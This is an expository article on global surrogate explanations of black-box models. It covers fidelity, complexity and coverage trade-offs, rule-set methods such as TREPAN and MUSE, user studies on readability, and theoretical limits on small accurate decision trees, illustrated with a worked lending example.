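# Fidelity and simplicity in global surrogate explanations, and how accurate summaries can mislead

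## What a global surrogate is and how it is built

A global surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates a large or secret one. Lenders, hospitals and courts use predictive models to score applicants, patients and defendants. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read, such as a neural network with thousands of weights or a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Companies keep others private. In both cases an outsider can do little more than feed in inputs and record outputs, so researchers call the model a black box. The surrogate is usually a short decision tree, a few if-then rules or a linear formula. An analyst trains it on the black box's outputs and gives it to readers as a summary of how the black box behaves over all inputs.

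An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants an explanation of one decision. Local explanation methods provide this by fitting a simple model around a single input. A global explanation, as Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues define it in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), covers the whole logic of the black box. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) recommend local explanations for a decision maker who will review every output, and global ones for validating a model that will later decide without human involvement. Such a model has to be vetted before deployment because nobody will be reading explanations of its individual decisions afterwards.

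Local explanations also leave a data scientist to validate each prediction separately, so Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extract one tree for the whole model. According to Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, experts who inspect a whole model typically want to know whether its decisions make sense, in which subgroups it makes errors, and how it treats a subgroup they already have in mind. However, a surrogate that has to fit the entire domain may smooth away regions where the black box behaves differently (*Context-Adaptive Inference*, 2026).

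The method goes back to the mid-1990s. Neural networks were predicting more accurately than decision trees on many problems, but people could read the trees and not the networks. Most existing techniques for extracting rules from a network restricted its architecture or training, or assumed that each hidden unit worked roughly like an on-off switch. The TREPAN algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* ignored the network's internals and used it only as an oracle. It submitted cases, recorded the class that the network assigned to each, and grew a decision tree from the results. Craven and Shavlik noted that the same procedure should work on other opaque models, and it does. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists TREPAN among the forerunners of today's surrogates. It defines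 a surrogate as a tree, rule list or sparse linear model trained to approximate a "teacher", a definition that also fits TREPAN's trees.

### From queries to a summary

In this invented example, an auditor wants to summarize a lender's model. The auditor can submit applications and read the decisions but cannot see the model. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 earn at least 40,000 a year, and the model approves all of them except 30 who are under 25 and work part-time. It refuses all 400 who earn less, 20 of whom are also under 25 and work part-time. In total, the model approves 570 applicants and refuses 430.

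The auditor first needs inputs. Yuan and colleagues reuse the data that trained the black box, but real records are limited. One of Bastani and colleagues' tests, on diabetes risk, had 404 training patients and 384 features. The auditor can generate unlimited artificial inputs, but they have to resemble the population, which is difficult. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it can combine values that never occur together. Bastani and colleagues fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs and sample from that.

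Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested such sampling by adding random noise to real people's values for five numerical features from US census records. About 73% of the resulting cases broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative, and noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Burger studied local surrogates, which use noise around one person, so the figure does not carry over directly to global ones. But the same problem affects a global surrogate trained on invented inputs, which partly reflects the black box's predictions for people who could not exist.

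Next the auditor runs every input through the black box and records the outputs as training labels for the surrogate. The auditor does not use data on whether the applicants later repaid their loans, because the surrogate is meant to predict the black box's output.

The auditor then fits the tree, which starts as a single leaf that assigns the majority output to every applicant. The algorithm looks for the condition that best separates approvals from refusals. Bastani and colleagues score each candidate condition with Gini impurity, a standard measure equal to one minus the sum of the squared shares of each output. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group have different outputs. For the lender's applicants, it starts at 0.49. Splitting at an income of 40,000 produces a group of 400 who are all refused and a group of 600 of whom 95% are approved, which lowers the weighted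 impurity to about 0.06. If the auditor allows only one split, the finished tree approves applicants with an income of at least 40,000 and refuses the rest.

Each split divides the cases, so the lower branches of a larger tree rest on very few. TREPAN reduces this problem by generating new cases that satisfy all the conditions higher up the branch and querying the network for their labels. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split. To choose which leaf to expand, TREPAN multiplies the estimated share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree, then picks the leaf with the largest product. The lender's high-income leaf scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the low-income leaf scores zero, so TREPAN would make any further split at the high-income leaf.

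Repeated extraction by sampling can produce different trees from the same model. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of corresponding nodes matched, and with 20,000, 67% matched.

The rule learner in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) first collects conditions that occur often in the data, then searches for a small collection of rules that reproduces the black box's labels. Its output is a decision set, whose rules have no order. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones did not apply, so a reader has to keep those in mind. Decision sets avoid this but need a tie-break for cases that match two rules. Lakkaraju and Caruana pick the rule that agrees more often with the black box.

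An analyst can build a linear surrogate by fitting a formula to the black box's outputs with least squares. Language models can now write such formulas too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine 32 prediction models built on data from a large stroke trial. Its only tool ran the code it wrote and returned a prediction model's outputs for any patients it made up. A typical session took 16 minutes and 12 uses of the tool, and ended with a formula for the prediction model's predicted risk.

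The last step is to compare the surrogate with the model on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. Suppose the auditor fitted the tree to an earlier batch of applicants with the same pattern and held out the lender's 1,000 applicants for this comparison. The one-line summary and the model agree on 970 of them.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The usual score for this comparison is fidelity, the share of cases on which surrogate and black box give the same output. For a surrogate g, a black box b and a dataset X, Aïvodji and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to

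fidelity(g) = (number of cases x in X for which g(x) = b(x)) ÷ (number of cases in X)

The lender's summary has a fidelity of 97%. The model refuses all 50 young part-time workers whatever they earn, but the summary leaves out this exception, which accounts for all 30 disagreements between the two.

When the black box outputs a number, the surrogate rarely matches it exactly, so analysts use a measure of fit, commonly R². R² is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's total squared error to that of always guessing the black box's average output. Liu and Yang report a mean R² of 0.976 for the language model's formulas and 0.959 for an analyst's, computed on patients who entered the trial after those in the training data.

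Both scores depend on the inputs used to compute them. Burger defines fidelity as agreement under a specified evaluation distribution, so a different mix of applicants would give the lender's summary a different score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts empirical fidelity with a much stricter standard, which requires the surrogate to equal the black box on every input in the domain. Few published surrogates are designed to meet that standard.

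Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, such as whether the borrower repaid. Craven and Shavlik reported both scores on four tasks, along with the accuracy of C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
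| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter task, which is to recognise the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, shows that a surrogate can predict almost as well as the model it describes and still misdescribe that model in some cases. The tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagreed on 14.3% of cases, or about one in seven. Because there are two possible classes, either the network or the tree must be right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right on nearly 9% of the cases and the tree alone on nearly 6%.

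A surrogate can also be a fairly close copy of a mediocre model. On a small prostate cancer dataset, Bastani and colleagues' random forest scored 0.749 against the true outcomes on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The tree they extracted scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions. Such a copy is right for an audit, because a summary that corrected the model's mistakes would hide them. Burger concludes that fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate assessments.

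### Complexity and coverage

A surrogate with perfect fidelity is useless if nobody can read it. Researchers use complexity as a proxy for readability and measure it by counting the leaves, levels or internal nodes of a tree, the rules in a set and the conditions in each rule, or the non-zero coefficients in a linear formula. Yuan and colleagues also count how many value ranges each feature has, because they consider "low, medium or high" easier to understand than many different numerical thresholds.

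Counts of nodes and conditions can disagree about which tree is simpler. TREPAN can test several conditions at one node, such as whether at least two out of three hold. On the heart data, its trees averaged 11.8 internal nodes and 20.8 separate conditions, while C4.5's averaged 17.5 of each. Craven and Shavlik concluded from the counts, without testing readers, that their trees were about as comprehensible as the ordinary ones. A surrogate can also be long. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not read the longer formulas at a glance and that shortening them would reduce fidelity.

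Coverage is the share of inputs that the summary specifically describes. Rule sets often leave some inputs uncovered. Lakkaraju and Caruana count a case as covered if it satisfies the conditions of at least one rule, and give all other cases a default label, which is the black box's most common output among them. They have to reward coverage separately because their penalty for disagreement counts only cases that match a rule. Otherwise, a set with one narrow rule that rarely disagrees with the black box would score very well. Yuan and colleagues measure coverage both for each rule and for the whole set, as the share of the data matched.

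Other authors use "coverage", or near-synonyms, for the region that a surrogate should describe. By that definition, a local surrogate covers a neighbourhood and a global one covers every input, even if half the inputs fall to the default. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found the existing definitions vague and partly concerned with this local-global distinction. *Context-Adaptive Inference* uses the word for the fraction of test cases on which the local fit is acceptable, which is closer to fidelity. For judging a summary, the relevant sense is the narrow one, which counts only the cases the summary makes specific statements about and excludes omissions and defaults.

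Even then, coverage depends on how the analyst writes the summary. If the lender's summary is written as one rule, "approve if income is at least 40,000", with refusal as the default, its coverage is 60%. Adding a second rule, "refuse if income is below 40,000", raises coverage to 100% but changes no outputs, so fidelity stays at 97%. Both versions cover the 30 young part-time applicants with good incomes, because a rule matches them, even though it gives the wrong output.

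## What is lost when the surrogate is made smaller

An analyst can shrink a surrogate by capping its depth or its number of rules, or by penalising each condition it uses. The first details lost are usually those that change the output for the fewest cases. The smallest summary of the lender's model approves everyone, which agrees with the model on 570 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 57%. One split on income raises this to 97%, and adding the exception for applicants under 25 who work part-time brings it to 100%. The exception adds only 3 points, but an auditor needs to know about it most, since most readers would have guessed that a lender favours higher incomes.

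Fidelity can also stop rising just before a split that reveals something important. To isolate the exception, the tree must split on age and then on part-time work. Suppose 100 of the 600 high earners are under 25. After the age split, their branch holds 70 approvals and 30 refusals, so its leaf still predicts approval and fidelity stays at 97%. Fidelity rises only after the split on part-time work. Gini impurity among the high earners falls from 0.095 to 0.07 at the age split, so a tree grown by impurity would keep splitting. An analyst who stops as soon as fidelity levels off would keep the income rule and never find the exception.

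### Putting a price on size

Lakkaraju and Caruana wrote the trade-off into a single objective for their system, BETA. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, used the same objective for its successor, MUSE. Both systems produce two-level decision sets. The outer conditions pick out a group, such as applicants who earn at least 40,000, and the rules inside describe what the black box does with that group. Leaving aside some constants that keep every term positive, the systems search for the rule set with the highest

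score = a × cover − b × disagreement − c × conditions − d × rule overlap − e × feature overlap

The letters a to e are weights. Cover is the number of cases covered. Disagreement is the number of matching cases where the black box's output differs from the rule's, summed over all rules. The number of conditions includes a group's outer conditions once for every rule inside it. Rule overlap is the number of cases that two rules share, summed over all pairs of rules. Feature overlap is the number of features that appear both in a group's definition and in the rules inside it.

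When disagreement is counted this way, adding a rule can never reduce the total, because the older, broader rule still matches the exceptional cases and gets them wrong. To account for exceptions, the search has to replace the broad rule with narrower ones. The table compares four summaries of the lender's model, written as single-level rules for simplicity.

| Summary | Rules | Conditions | Cover | Disagreement | Cases matching two rules | Fidelity |
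|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two income rules | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Income rules plus a rule refusing young part-time workers | 3 | 4 | 1,000 | 30 | 50 | 100% |
| Approval rule split to exclude young part-time workers, who get their own rule | 4 | 9 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Approval rule split in the same way, with no rule for the 30 it excludes | 3 | 6 | 970 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Adding the exception to the income rules gives a perfect summary, because the tie-break favours the rule that agrees more often with the black box. But this summary scores lower than the income rules alone, because it is scored as having more conditions, more overlap and no less disagreement. Splitting the approval rule instead removes all 30 disagreements but adds seven conditions, so it scores higher than the income rules only if 30b is greater than 7c. With ten times as many applicants in the same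 proportions, the gain would be 300b and the penalty would still be 7c.

In the last row, the 30 young part-time workers with good incomes match no rule, so the default applies to them. The default is refusal because the model refuses all of them, so fidelity is still 100%. If the weight on cover is low, this version can score highest, giving the reader a summary that matches the model's decision on every applicant but never mentions the group.

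In the MUSE experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues set hard limits in addition to the weights. They allowed at most 20 rules, five groups, and seven conditions in either part of a rule, and each part had to come from a list of combinations that hold for at least 1% of the data. To set the weights, they started each at 100 and lowered them one at a time, stopping when the summary no longer covered 95% of a validation sample, when more than 5% of cases matched several rules, or when agreement with the black box was no longer above 85%. The lender's two income rules pass all three tests without the exception.

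Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance efficiently. Both systems therefore use a local search that removes and swaps rules and is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This does little to ensure fidelity, because the full score includes the large constants left out above, and with equal weights an empty rule set already receives nearly all of them. A search can also fail because no small and accurate rule set exists.

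### Measured fidelity

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on records of about 86,000 defendants in bail cases, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 people whom doctors had diagnosed with depression or found healthy. Their detailed results are for a five-layer neural network on the depression data. They compared MUSE with ordinary decision sets and with Bayesian decision lists, a statistical method for learning short rule lists, both trained on the network's outputs. They also compared it with a variant of LIME, a local explanation method, that used a small decision set as each local model.

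MUSE and the ordinary decision sets had the best trade-offs between fidelity and number of rules. MUSE had a clearer advantage in rule length. It reached about 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Lakkaraju and Caruana had reported about 85% for BETA on the same dataset at the same average length. BETA also reached about 85% with five groups, while LIME needed about 20 local models to match it.

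Ten conditions per rule is a lot to read, and a set at the 20-rule limit would contain 200 conditions, counting repeats. At 80% fidelity, that set would still give the wrong output for one person in five, or about 6,600 of the 33,000. The rules covered 95% to 98% of people, so 660 to 1,650 would match no rule and receive the default label.

Another team tested MUSE and got results in the same range. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) reports that MUSE's fidelity to a neural network was 88% on census income data and about 87% on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. On three collections of short texts, with a different kind of network, fidelity was between 72% and 75%.

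MUSE can produce shorter summaries when the user chooses which features define the groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated this choice by picking features at random, and compared MUSE with versions of the other rule learners that ran separately inside each group. At equal fidelity, MUSE's summaries had 22% fewer rules than the decision sets and 38% fewer than the decision lists. Lakkaraju and Bastani later used control over features to build misleading summaries, by adding constraints to MUSE that keep prohibited features out.

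Yuan and colleagues set thresholds for individual rules instead of weights for the whole set. The user chooses a rule's minimum fidelity, minimum coverage and maximum length. The algorithm collects qualifying rules from a random forest that imitates the black box, then picks a small subset that together covers as many cases as possible. When they raised the minimum fidelity per rule from 70% to 90% on ten datasets, coverage dropped considerably on every dataset as the threshold approached 90%, because too few rules qualified. A strict threshold therefore removes inaccurate rules but leaves more cases unexplained.

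A looser threshold would hide the lender's exception in a different way. In each tree of the forest, the algorithm takes the first rule that meets all the thresholds and ignores the branches below it. If the analyst divided income at 40,000, the lender's approval rule would meet even a 90% threshold, since it is right for 95% of the applicants it matches. Another tree might supply a rule for young part-time workers. But the two income rules already match all 1,000 applicants, so a third would not increase coverage, and the algorithm would discard it.

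Yuan and colleagues also compared their rule sets with single surrogate trees, requiring each rule to have a fidelity of at least 85%. On most datasets, their sets matched every case with only two conditions per rule. A single tree had to grow deeper to match as many, because all its rules share the conditions near the root. But the tree usually needed fewer rules. The sets used up to about 15 on nine of the ten datasets. As with TREPAN's trees, which summary looks simpler depends on what is counted, here the conditions per rule or the number of rules.

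### Describing a smaller region

An analyst can also keep a surrogate small by describing the black box over a smaller region of inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) treat the size of this region as a third quantity alongside fidelity and complexity, and call it coverage, in the broader sense of the word. A narrower region usually allows higher fidelity at the same complexity, or the same fidelity with a simpler surrogate, since even a strongly curved boundary looks almost straight close up. For the lender's 100 high earners under 25, one condition, part-time work, describes the model perfectly, but this summary doesn't cover the other 900 applicants.

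Most of Poyiadzi and colleagues' experiments use toy data with two features. In one, they trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then drew circles of various sizes around one point, sampled 2,000 inputs from each circle, and fitted a logistic regression, a linear formula for the odds of each output, to the network's answers. The formula reproduced both classes more accurately as the circle shrank, until the improvement levelled off. On a diabetes dataset with more features, they varied the number of non-zero coefficients and again found that fidelity tended to rise as the region shrank, even without more coefficients. A small region can still be hard to approximate, because an analyst may choose the part where the black box is most irregular.

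The formula's meaning also changed with the region. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle, so higher values appeared to favour one class, but it was negative in the narrower circles. Poyiadzi and colleagues repeated the fit 500 times at each radius, with fresh samples of 200 points. A coefficient still changed from negative to positive as the radius grew, which makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation.

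Suppose a black box takes a single feature x and outputs x², and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares to inputs spread evenly between p and q. The line's slope is p + q. Between −1 and 3 the slope is 2, so the output seems to rise with x, but between −1 and 0 the slope is −1, so the output seems to fall. Each line is the best fit for its range, but anyone who used the line for the wider range to explain an input of −0.5 would get the direction wrong.

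The same thing can happen when a population contains distinct groups. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a large group can dominate a single global fit, and that a trend in the whole population can reverse within every subgroup. If several groups are about equally large, the fit may describe an average case that matches none of them. A global coefficient can therefore misrepresent how the black box treats a particular applicant, even when it helps produce a good overall score.

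One response is to choose several local models that together describe the whole input space. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with a large collection of local explanations, typically 500, and measures the error of each on every case. A greedy algorithm then selects models one at a time, always adding the one that most improves the selected set. The goal can be the lowest average error, the largest share of cases that at least one model fits within a set tolerance, or a mixture of both. For each of these goals, the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

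Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets. In the results they highlight, about five local models approximated the black box on new cases as well as the full 500 did, or better, and adding more brought little improvement. In one example, the black box was a random forest that distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. ExplainReduce condensed 500 local explanations into four formulas whose coefficients were consistent with physical theory. For instance, in the formulas, wider jets were more likely to come from gluons.

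A reader still has to know which of the five models applies to a given case. Seppäläinen and colleagues assign a new case to the model of the nearest training case. A computer can do this, but it does not tell a reader in words where each model applies, as the outer conditions of a two-level decision set do. They also acknowledge that their selection ignores where in the data each model's cases lie. Their coverage figures are similarly generous, because a case counts as covered if any of the selected models fits it, and checking the fit requires the black box's answer.

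On the census income data, a single linear formula had a lower average error on new cases than even the full collections of local linear models. But its error was within the tolerance for only about 60% of cases, fewer than for the collections. Which summary is better depends on whether the reader wants a low average error or an acceptable answer for as many people as possible.

*Incremental XAI* (2024) argues that methods of this kind require people to remember a separate explanation for each region and work out how the explanations relate. It proposes giving one base explanation for most cases and describing each smaller region only by how it differs. For the lender, that would be the income rule followed by "except applicants under 25 who work part-time".

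### Whether shorter summaries are easier to read

The case for small surrogates assumes that people understand them better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Their four experiments involved 3,800 people and a model that predicts apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

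In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, some of them without any model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw a two-feature linear formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw the eight-feature linear formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

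Being able to predict the model did not help people use it well. Participants with the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. The formula also made mistakes harder to notice. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, this gives $1.19 million, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. Participants who saw a formula made worse estimates of this price than those who saw only the predictions, and participants with no model did better than both groups.

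A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. The third, with 1,000 people who wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, did not find that formulas made mistakes harder to correct. In the fourth, 800 people saw the two-feature model, and the formula again made mistakes harder to correct, except when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of a formula distract people from the case in front of them. If so, shortening the formula to two features did not prevent the distraction.

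These participants saw the model's actual formula, so someone who learned it well could predict the model's outputs well. A person who learns a surrogate equally well will also learn its errors, and will confidently but wrongly predict that the lender approves a 23-year-old part-time worker with a good income.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied decision sets, the format that BETA and MUSE build on. They wrote the rules by hand. The tasks involved recommending meals or medicines to fictional aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other criteria for analysis. Participants worked out what a system would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether changing one input would make a recommendation right or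 wrong.

The rule sets in the length experiment had 2, 5 or 10 lines. People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each additional line, so they took roughly 8 or 9 seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. A newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of conditions that later rules refer to, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, even though this made the lines longer. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

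None of these changes significantly affected participants' accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made any difficulty show up in response times instead. Their screening had also removed many people who struggled with the practice questions. The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. Questions about the effect of changing an input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions in the length experiment, and people got more of them wrong. An auditor asks this harder kind of question when checking whether an applicant would have succeeded at a different age.

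Lage and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. They cite a third study, in which Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. A short summary may be quick to read but leave out what people need to understand the system.

Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a smaller study of MUSE itself. They gave each of 33 people one kind of summary of the depression network and asked five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to receive the label "healthy".

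| Summary | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, with groups chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The last row comes from a separate group of 11 people. Their summaries used the features in the question, such as smoking and exercise, to define the groups, and they answered in about half the time. Organising a summary around what the reader wants to know seems to help a great deal, although the participant groups were small and the study did not vary length separately from format. A more serious limitation is that Lakkaraju and colleagues checked the answers against the summary's rules and not against the network, so a participant could score 100% and still be wrong about the network wherever the summary was wrong.

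No study here measured how well people cope with 20 rules of ten conditions each, a set far larger than the 10 lines that Lage and colleagues tested. But the lender's summary is well within the range they tested. If their estimates carry over, a line about young part-time workers would take the reader about one second more, and about six more on top of that if it introduced a new term for the group.

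## When a small and accurate summary can exist at all

A surrogate with 85% fidelity may be the best that its size allows, or the fitting algorithm may have missed a better one of the same size. A better search could find the missed surrogate, but if none exists, the analyst has to use a larger summary, describe the black box in different terms, or accept the errors. A small tree reproduces the lender's model exactly, but some black boxes have no such tree.

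### A model with no small tree

Suppose a black box takes k yes-or-no features and outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are true, a function called parity. Suppose also that all 2^k combinations of feature values are equally likely, and that the surrogate is a tree that tests one feature at a time.

The path to any leaf at a depth less than k skips at least one feature. The inputs that reach the leaf can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that feature. Changing one feature changes whether the count is odd or even, so the black box gives opposite outputs for the two inputs, and either label is right for exactly half of the leaf's inputs. Every tree of depth less than k therefore has a fidelity of 50%, the same as answering "yes" every time. An exact tree must test all k features on every path, so it needs 2^k leaves, or 1,024 when k is 10.

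Trees between these extremes also gain little fidelity for their size. Only the leaves that test all k features do better than chance, so fidelity is 50% plus half the share of inputs that reach such leaves. With ten features, 90% fidelity requires at least 820 such leaves. No early split provides most of the fidelity, as the split on income did for the lender.

If the analyst may use parity as a test, a single split on whether an odd number of the ten features are true gives a perfect summary. The size of a summary therefore depends on which tests it can use. The lender's exact tree also shrinks from three splits to two if "young part-time worker" is a predefined feature, although the reader then has to learn the term.

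Whether a small and accurate summary can exist also depends on the mix of inputs. If no input has more than one true feature, parity is the same as "at least one feature is true", and a tree that checks the ten features in turn needs only 11 leaves.

### How much the fitting method loses

Parity can also prevent an algorithm from finding a small tree that does exist. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a black box with n features whose output is the parity of two of them. A tree with four leaves reproduces it exactly. But neither feature alone is correlated with the output, so no first split lowers the impurity, and a greedy algorithm's splitting criterion doesn't favor the two relevant features over the others. The tree may grow to on the order of 2^n leaves, about a million for 20 features,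 before it does better than chance.

Blanc and colleagues' remedy is to score each feature by how well small groups of features that include it correlate with the output. When all inputs are equally likely, their method builds a tree whose error is close to a constant multiple of the lowest error possible with a given number of leaves, but this tree may have far more leaves than that number.

*Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) acknowledges that real data may rarely look like parity. But it proves that greedy methods also have limits on monotone functions, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the output from "yes" to "no".

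Building trees greedily usually loses only a little accuracy on ordinary datasets. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared greedy trees with provably optimal ones on 109 datasets. With maximum depth set to three, four and five, the optimal trees were on average 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate. Greedy trees with no depth limit were marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but about five times larger. These scores measure accuracy against true labels, so they are only a rough guide to how much fidelity a surrogate loses when it is built greedily.

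Van der Linden and colleagues generated cases from known trees of depth three and found that more data did not close the gap between greedy and optimal trees. Greedy trees limited to that depth levelled off at 98% accuracy after about 1,000 cases, while the optimal trees reached 100%. Greedy trees without the limit also reached 100%, but with 11 leaves instead of eight. An analyst who can query a black box can label as many cases as they like, but this result suggests that more cases will not make up for a greedy search.

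A full search may not be necessary either. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reports that many near-optimal trees make nearly greedy choices close to their leaves. A search that is thorough near the root and greedy further down can therefore find a near-optimal tree.

However, no efficient method is likely to work for every black box. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) considers a learner that can query the black box and knows that some tree with s leaves matches it exactly. It proves that finding a tree of that size is NP-hard, even if the tree is allowed a small, fixed error rate. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extends the result to trees that are larger by any constant factor, such as 100. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no small tree exists.

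Both results allow for the worst-case distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues note that an almost polynomial-time algorithm exists when all inputs are equally likely. Exact solvers can also handle shallow trees on datasets with hundreds of thousands of cases. An analyst can run one on the black box's outputs to separate the two kinds of loss. If the best tree of depth four matches the black box on 85% of the sample, no other tree of that depth built from the same tests can do better on that sample.

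### Three possibilities for a black box

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study which black boxes have accurate shallow trees at all, rather than how to find those trees. Let c be a black box with two outputs, H the family of tests that the tree may use, P a population of inputs, and ε the tolerated infidelity. Let D(ε, P) be the depth of the shallowest tree built from H that disagrees with c on at most a share ε of P. Their theorem requires H to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of tests is. Thresholds on single features and on weighted sums of features both meet this requirement. Exactly one of three cases then holds.

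| Case | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Trees cannot approximate c | For some P and some ε > 0, no finite tree is accurate enough |
| Trees can approximate c, but with no general bound on depth | D(ε, P) is always finite, but no function f gives D(ε, P) ≤ f(ε) for every P, even if the bound need only hold once ε is small enough for that P |
| Trees of constant depth can approximate c | There is a number κ such that D(ε, P) ≤ κ for every P and every ε > 0 |

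Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a black box that outputs "yes" for points inside a ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is a disk. If the tests use only the horizontal coordinate, the tree can only cut the plane into vertical strips. It cannot separate a point inside the disk from a point directly above it that lies outside the disk, so this is the first case.

If the tests can be any half-spaces (in the plane, straight cuts in any direction), enough cuts can approximate the disk as closely as desired. But as the population concentrates around the disk's edge, the tree needs more and more cuts to classify it, so the disk belongs to the second case.

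The disk moves to the third case if no inputs fall in a narrow band just outside it. A polygon whose edges stay within the band then separates the two outputs perfectly for every population. A regular polygon needs 11 sides if the band is 5% as wide as the disk's radius, and 223 sides if it is 0.01% as wide.

Bressan and colleagues prove that there is no fourth case in which trees have to deepen slowly as the reader demands more accuracy. They start with trees that only slightly beat guessing, for instance trees wrong on at most 45% of inputs, and ask whether some fixed depth d achieves this for every population. If no depth does, then each depth fails for some population, and any proposed bound on depth fails for a suitable mixture of these populations. If some depth d does, a majority vote among a fixed number r of such trees is accurate enough for any population and any tolerance. Stacking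 the r trees on top of each other turns the vote into a single tree of depth rd.

That depth is constant, but it can still be enormous. Stacking 15 trees of depth three produces a tree of depth 45. Parity also falls into the third case because its exact tree never needs a depth greater than k, yet with 20 features this tree has more than a million leaves. Every black box with a fixed number of yes-or-no features falls into this case if the tree may test each feature. The theorem separates bounded depth from unbounded depth, but a tree of bounded depth may still be too large for anyone to read. The theorem provides no efficient way to find the tree, and a different population or tolerance may require a different tree.

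### Explanations shorter than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures size by Kolmogorov complexity, which does not require choosing a vocabulary of tests. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem shows that any explanation g with K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, must give a different output from f for at least one input. The proof is that if g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

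The theorem is hard to apply to an actual black box because no algorithm can compute K(f) in general. Finding a short program for f shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one does not exist. Even a network with a million weights may compute a very simple function.

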